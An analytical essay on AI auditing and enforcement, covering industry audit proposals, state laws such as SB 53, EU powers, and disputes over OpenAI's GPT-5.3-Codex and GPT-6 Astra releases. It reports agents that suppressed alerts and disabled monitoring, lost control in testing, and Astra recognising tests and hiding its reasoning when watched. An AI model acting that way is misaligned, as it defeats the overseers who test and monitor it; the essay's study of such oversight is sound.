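Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Hassabis's proposed industry-funded body would instead test every developer's most powerful models. It was inspired by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. FINRA is also funded by fees from the firms it supervises, but a broker that dislikes its findings cannot hire someone else. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises FINRA.

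An AI body with the same funding but none of those powers would be much weaker. Companies could leave, or threaten to, whenever it was about to fail one of their models. Legal backing would deal with that threat, and government supervision would partly answer Gomez's objection that the largest companies would write rules to suit themselves. Congress would presumably have to provide both.

The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, are far less specific. The ten principles came out of talks with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others, which began at the king's Scottish residence in September. They call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", for caution at the frontier, and for people to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that helped run the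 talks, said the aim was not to prescribe a system of regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Reports differ on whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says that they helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed and that there is no enforcement or duty to report. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the principles contain nothing an auditor could check. One principle says that developers who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account, but it does not specify by whom.

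### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than any of these agreements. From 2028, it requires annual audits of large developers with revenue above $500 million, and they can't withdraw from the requirement as Anthropic withdrew from its promise to pause.

An annual audit is slow by the industry's standards. Anthropic released at least four new models between July and November 2026, so by the time an auditor reported on one, customers might be using a model two releases newer. Annual audits are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

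The revenue threshold also creates unequal duties that don't correspond to danger. Suppose Tamarind, Juniper and Sorrel all train models large enough for such a law to cover, and an audit costs $6 million. Juniper earns relatively little because it keeps its best model for internal research.

| Company | Best model's ECI score | Annual revenue | Audit required? | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
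| Tamarind | 207 | $4 billion | Yes | 0.15% |
| Juniper | 203 | $400 million | No | None |
| Sorrel | 190 | $600 million | Yes | 1% |

Sorrel has the weakest model but the heaviest burden relative to its size, while Juniper, close behind the leader, is exempt. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would also be exempt. Because the obligation jumps at the threshold, a company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would owe an extra $6 million, so it might delay a few contracts until January.

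Revenue still has advantages as a threshold. Accountants already check it, and understating it would alarm a company's investors, whereas a developer can lower a capability score by testing half-heartedly. A revenue threshold also protects small companies from costs they can't afford, which was one of Gomez's concerns. A law could keep these advantages and still cover Juniper by requiring an audit of any company that passed either the revenue threshold or a second one, such as the compute used to train its largest model.

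California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. That would have given developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to choose the most lenient auditor. Because the approved organisations would have competed for customers, the attorney general would have had to be willing to withdraw approval from any that were too lenient.

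AB 1405, from the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out legally required audits, and required the agency to give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It wouldn't have required any developer to be audited, so it would work best alongside a law like SB 315, which creates demand for auditors whose conduct a state might then need to police.

### Who pays and who chooses

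Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It takes no payment from developers for its assessments, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It is harder to judge whether Accenture, which is working with Anthropic to fund more outside assessment, meets the standard.

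An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on a developer for access. METR can't study OpenAI's internal models unless OpenAI gives it access, and METR's staff have said that this affected how they wrote about the Hugging Face attack. A multi-year contract that the company couldn't cancel over an unfavourable report would reduce this pressure. Companies, meanwhile, worry that an evaluator might leave to join a rival. OpenAI's rules include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

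The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Each plant normally picked and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the plants then cut their pollution.

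AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a government could assign the auditors. One objection is that too few organisations are qualified. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and choosing at random among three or four candidates wouldn't change much. Repeating some of the work would still help, because an auditor who knows that another team may check the same records has a reason to be careful. But it is harder to measure whether a model is dangerous than how much smoke a chimney emits, so two honest teams would disagree more often.

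Another objection is that a government may not be independent either. The United States has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead might prefer auditors who find little wrong. Dividing the roles would make it harder to act on that preference. A public body could assign the auditors, a fund that neither it nor any one company controlled could pay them, and the auditors could publish without permission from either.

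## Disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

When an auditor finds that a developer has broken its own safety rules and the developer disagrees, someone has to decide who is right. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own policy required. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although outside testers had found little evidence either way about how safely it behaved. OpenAI's view has prevailed in both cases so far because nobody with the power to overrule the company has done so.

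### What the Midas Project claimed

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. It was the first model OpenAI launched as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) summarised the company's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards before a High model is released. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and requiring customers who often did high-risk security work to prove their identity.

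The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about a different set of safeguards, which protect against the model itself. A model that is good at hacking could, if it tried, switch off the company's monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for measures to stop a model rated High from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have these measures in place.

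The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53 had taken effect in January. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it prohibits misleading statements about whether they do. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law sets a low standard. A company can write whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

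OpenAI had published its defence with the model, in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal use of a High model required the extra safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High ability in cybersecurity came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

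Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The table shows when OpenAI would have needed the safeguards under each reading.

| | The rule covers every High model | The rule covers only High models with long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy | Required | Required |
| GPT-5.3-Codex lacks it | Required | Not required |

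OpenAI therefore has to be right twice, about what its framework means and about what its model can do.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

The evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench. A spokesperson said the company's experts had confirmed the results. The model also solved none of the challenges in a test by Irregular that requires planning and carrying out a multistage cyberattack.

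Other results in the same system card support the Midas Project's argument. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis and more than 50 million tokens. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

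OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. A company without a robust test for long-range autonomy can hardly rule that out either, so the same approach would have required the extra safeguards under either reading. Instead, OpenAI treated a lack of evidence of long-range autonomy as enough to go without them. This seems to be the weakest part of its defence.

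If OpenAI needed the safeguards, it probably didn't have them. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this wouldn't adequately protect against the risks of internal use. It thought the monitoring showed that the model had little tendency to misbehave, and Apollo Research likewise found low but not zero rates of covert deception. But Apollo also scored the model 0.88 out of 1 for its skill at sabotaging AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and warned that such gains could weaken any safety argument based on what a model is unable to do.

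OpenAI published its note on the day of the public release, when its staff were already using the model. If the framework required safeguards for internal use, that requirement already applied before OpenAI explained how it interpreted the framework. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first.

OpenAI's reading is sensible as policy, because a model that is skilled at hacking but loses track of its goal after an hour is less dangerous than one that can work for a week. It is less convincing as a defence under SB 53, because the law requires a company to follow the framework it published, and OpenAI has conceded that readers could interpret that framework as the Midas Project does.

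### What California has done since

The state's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It doesn't seem to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex in the ten months since.

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, this time about Astra. The group said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model. This accusation should be easier to resolve than the first because anyone can check what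 OpenAI has published, though the two sides could still disagree about how much detail an assessment needs.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

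Part of the state's case still resembles the Midas Project's. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The disputed safeguards should prevent such failures, but these came to light long after February, so they are weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex.

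A win for the state could affect OpenAI more than a fine under SB 53, because California wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has found.

During the state's investigation, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control, which could range from an agent opening a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face. California says that OpenAI has refused to give details and has answered the state's subpoenas mainly with published material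 and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

Other plaintiffs are asking courts to consider these questions. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

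### Why OpenAI released Astra

Rodriguez (2026) said in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that the "testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe" and that OpenAI "released it anyway". She didn't name the testers, but her description fits Apollo, whose three days of tests had been inconclusive. Apollo was judging the strength of its evidence and hadn't found Astra unsafe.

Apollo's main difficulty was that Astra often recognised when it was being tested. Rodriguez adds that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Developers rely on both behavioural tests and reading a model's reasoning, and both had become less reliable.

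OpenAI called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". It had some evidence that Astra was well aligned, including the simulated coding tasks in which Astra misbehaved less than the previous model. Rodriguez isn't convinced by the tests, because Astra could often recognise them as tests. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a direct reply.

OpenAI and its critics differ over what a company should do when test results are inconclusive, so they could agree on every result and still disagree about the release. A company might release a model unless it finds evidence of danger, or it might hold the model back until it has good evidence of safety. OpenAI's precautionary classifications of dangerous abilities come close to the second, stricter rule, but it used the first for Astra's behaviour and GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy.

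That may have been a mistake, but it wasn't clearly a broken promise. Nobody seems to have found a commitment by OpenAI to wait for outside testers to vouch for a model before releasing it. OpenAI could also argue that waiting for proof would mean never releasing anything, since nobody yet has a test that a capable model can't recognise.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports on 12 frontier launches, and thezvi identifies him as the lead writer of Astra's system card.

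Robinson alleged that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He argued that the company's habit of releasing systems, then finding and fixing problems, makes regular failures inevitable, and that these failures grow as models improve. He wanted frontier developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's error couldn't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, a problem close to the one Apollo had with Astra.

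OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, also sided with Robinson. He objected that shipping products with known flaws speeds up releases without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended learning from releases. He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned that because companies released models step by step. Brundage replied that he did not object to getting real-world experience, but that "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for the practice, had given licence to sloppiness.

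Robinson hired a public relations firm, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, although he said the decision to speak out was his alone. Hiring the firm is a modest reason for caution about how he presented his case, but his job is a stronger reason to take him seriously, since few people knew more about how OpenAI turned test results into public claims.

Robinson doesn't seem to have accused OpenAI of falsifying a result or putting a model in the wrong category. His essay is therefore weak evidence about either dispute, but he may be able to help resolve the first. He says he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework. If that version was already in force in February, he should know whether the drafters meant the extra safeguards to apply to every High model.

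### Three kinds of disagreement

People can disagree about how to measure a model, which category the result puts it in, and what that category requires of the developer. The table separates these questions for both models.

| Disagreement over | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measurement | How long can it work without help? | Does it behave as well in real use as in tests? | Testers using a method both sides accept |
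| The category | Is that long enough to count as long-range autonomy? | Did OpenAI rightly rate it Critical in cybersecurity? | Usually only the developer |
| What the category requires | Does a High rating alone trigger the extra safeguards? | Can a company release a model whose behaviour its testers can't judge? | A court or regulator, if a law or binding promise covers the question |

The right remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. More testing of GPT-5.3-Codex would be pointless if a High rating alone triggers the safeguards, because OpenAI would have needed them whatever the tests found. A court also can't determine whether Astra behaves well when it has no indication that it is being observed.

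### Agreed retests

Two sides that disagree about a measurement can agree on a new test and have an outsider run it. Suppose the invented company Tamarind and a critic agree that a model has long-range autonomy if it can complete at least half of all tasks that take a person 20 hours. An outside tester picks 100 such tasks at random, and the model completes 42. Its true success rate is probably between 33 and 52 percent, so it could still meet the threshold, as the critic claims. The two sides would need to have agreed in advance which of them prevails if the result is inconclusive, or to pay for more tasks.

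Agreeing on the definition also settles the dispute over the category. OpenAI had no threshold for long-range autonomy, so people could still have disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex even if it had been measured perfectly.

A retest would have helped less with Astra. Apollo could have done more in three weeks than in three days, but extra time doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. The two sides would need a better kind of test, or records of how the model behaves in real use.

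### SB 53's reports and penalties

SB 53 is best suited to disputes over what a framework requires, because it turns a developer's voluntary rules into legal duties. A judge would have to decide what OpenAI's wording means. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge might treat a safety framework the same way. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to write vague frameworks and explain them later. But reading frameworks this strictly could also lead companies to promise less.

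The law also requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to O'Melveny. If OpenAI covered GPT-5.3-Codex in such a report, the report might show how autonomous the company considered the model at the time.

The penalty is small for a frontier developer. Tamarind earns $4 billion a year, or about $77 million a week. If a new model would raise that by 5 percent, each week of delay would cost Tamarind $3.8 million, almost four times the maximum fine for one violation. A court might find several violations, and a public finding of lawbreaking could cost more than the fine. Still, a company that cared only about money would often release the model.

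### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can examine more of these questions itself. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these don't show whether a company is complying, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks, and it can ask for access to the source code.

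If an evaluation raises serious concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. It can also restrict sales of the model or order the company to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing access for an evaluation. For Tamarind, 3 percent would be $120 million, or 120 times the maximum for one violation under SB 53. The company could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

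The Commission would still have to apply the Act's requirements, so it might find that OpenAI had complied with European law and never decide what the Preparedness Framework meant. The Act also focuses on models that companies put on the European market, so it is less suited to a dispute about internal use. The Commission's experts would face the same problem with Astra that Apollo did. The Commission doesn't seem to have announced an evaluation of either model.

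### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can show what a company knew. For example, if an OpenAI engineer had written to colleagues in January that the framework clearly required the safeguards, that message would be strong evidence against the claim that the company had always meant something else, and no outside test could reveal the message.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but speaking up can still be risky. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were ordinary discipline, but employees considering taking documents to a regulator will have noticed them. California has asked anyone with relevant information to contact the attorney general, according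 to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

### When nobody decides

Without an arbiter, the developer's view prevails because it controls the release. OpenAI did not have to persuade the Midas Project or Apollo. This has some advantages, because critics can be wrong, and rivals could easily abuse a system in which any complaint blocked a release.

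But a developer that interprets its own rules can resolve every doubt in its own favour, and a slow arbiter does little to prevent that. OpenAI has released several stronger models since February. A court ruling against it now would come too late to affect how the company introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, though it would clarify the rules for later models.

A developer could reduce the problem without waiting for a court by promising in its framework to follow the stricter reading when a rule has two reasonable ones, until it publishes a clarification. Had OpenAI made that promise, it would have needed the extra safeguards, or a revised framework, before its staff began using GPT-5.3-Codex.
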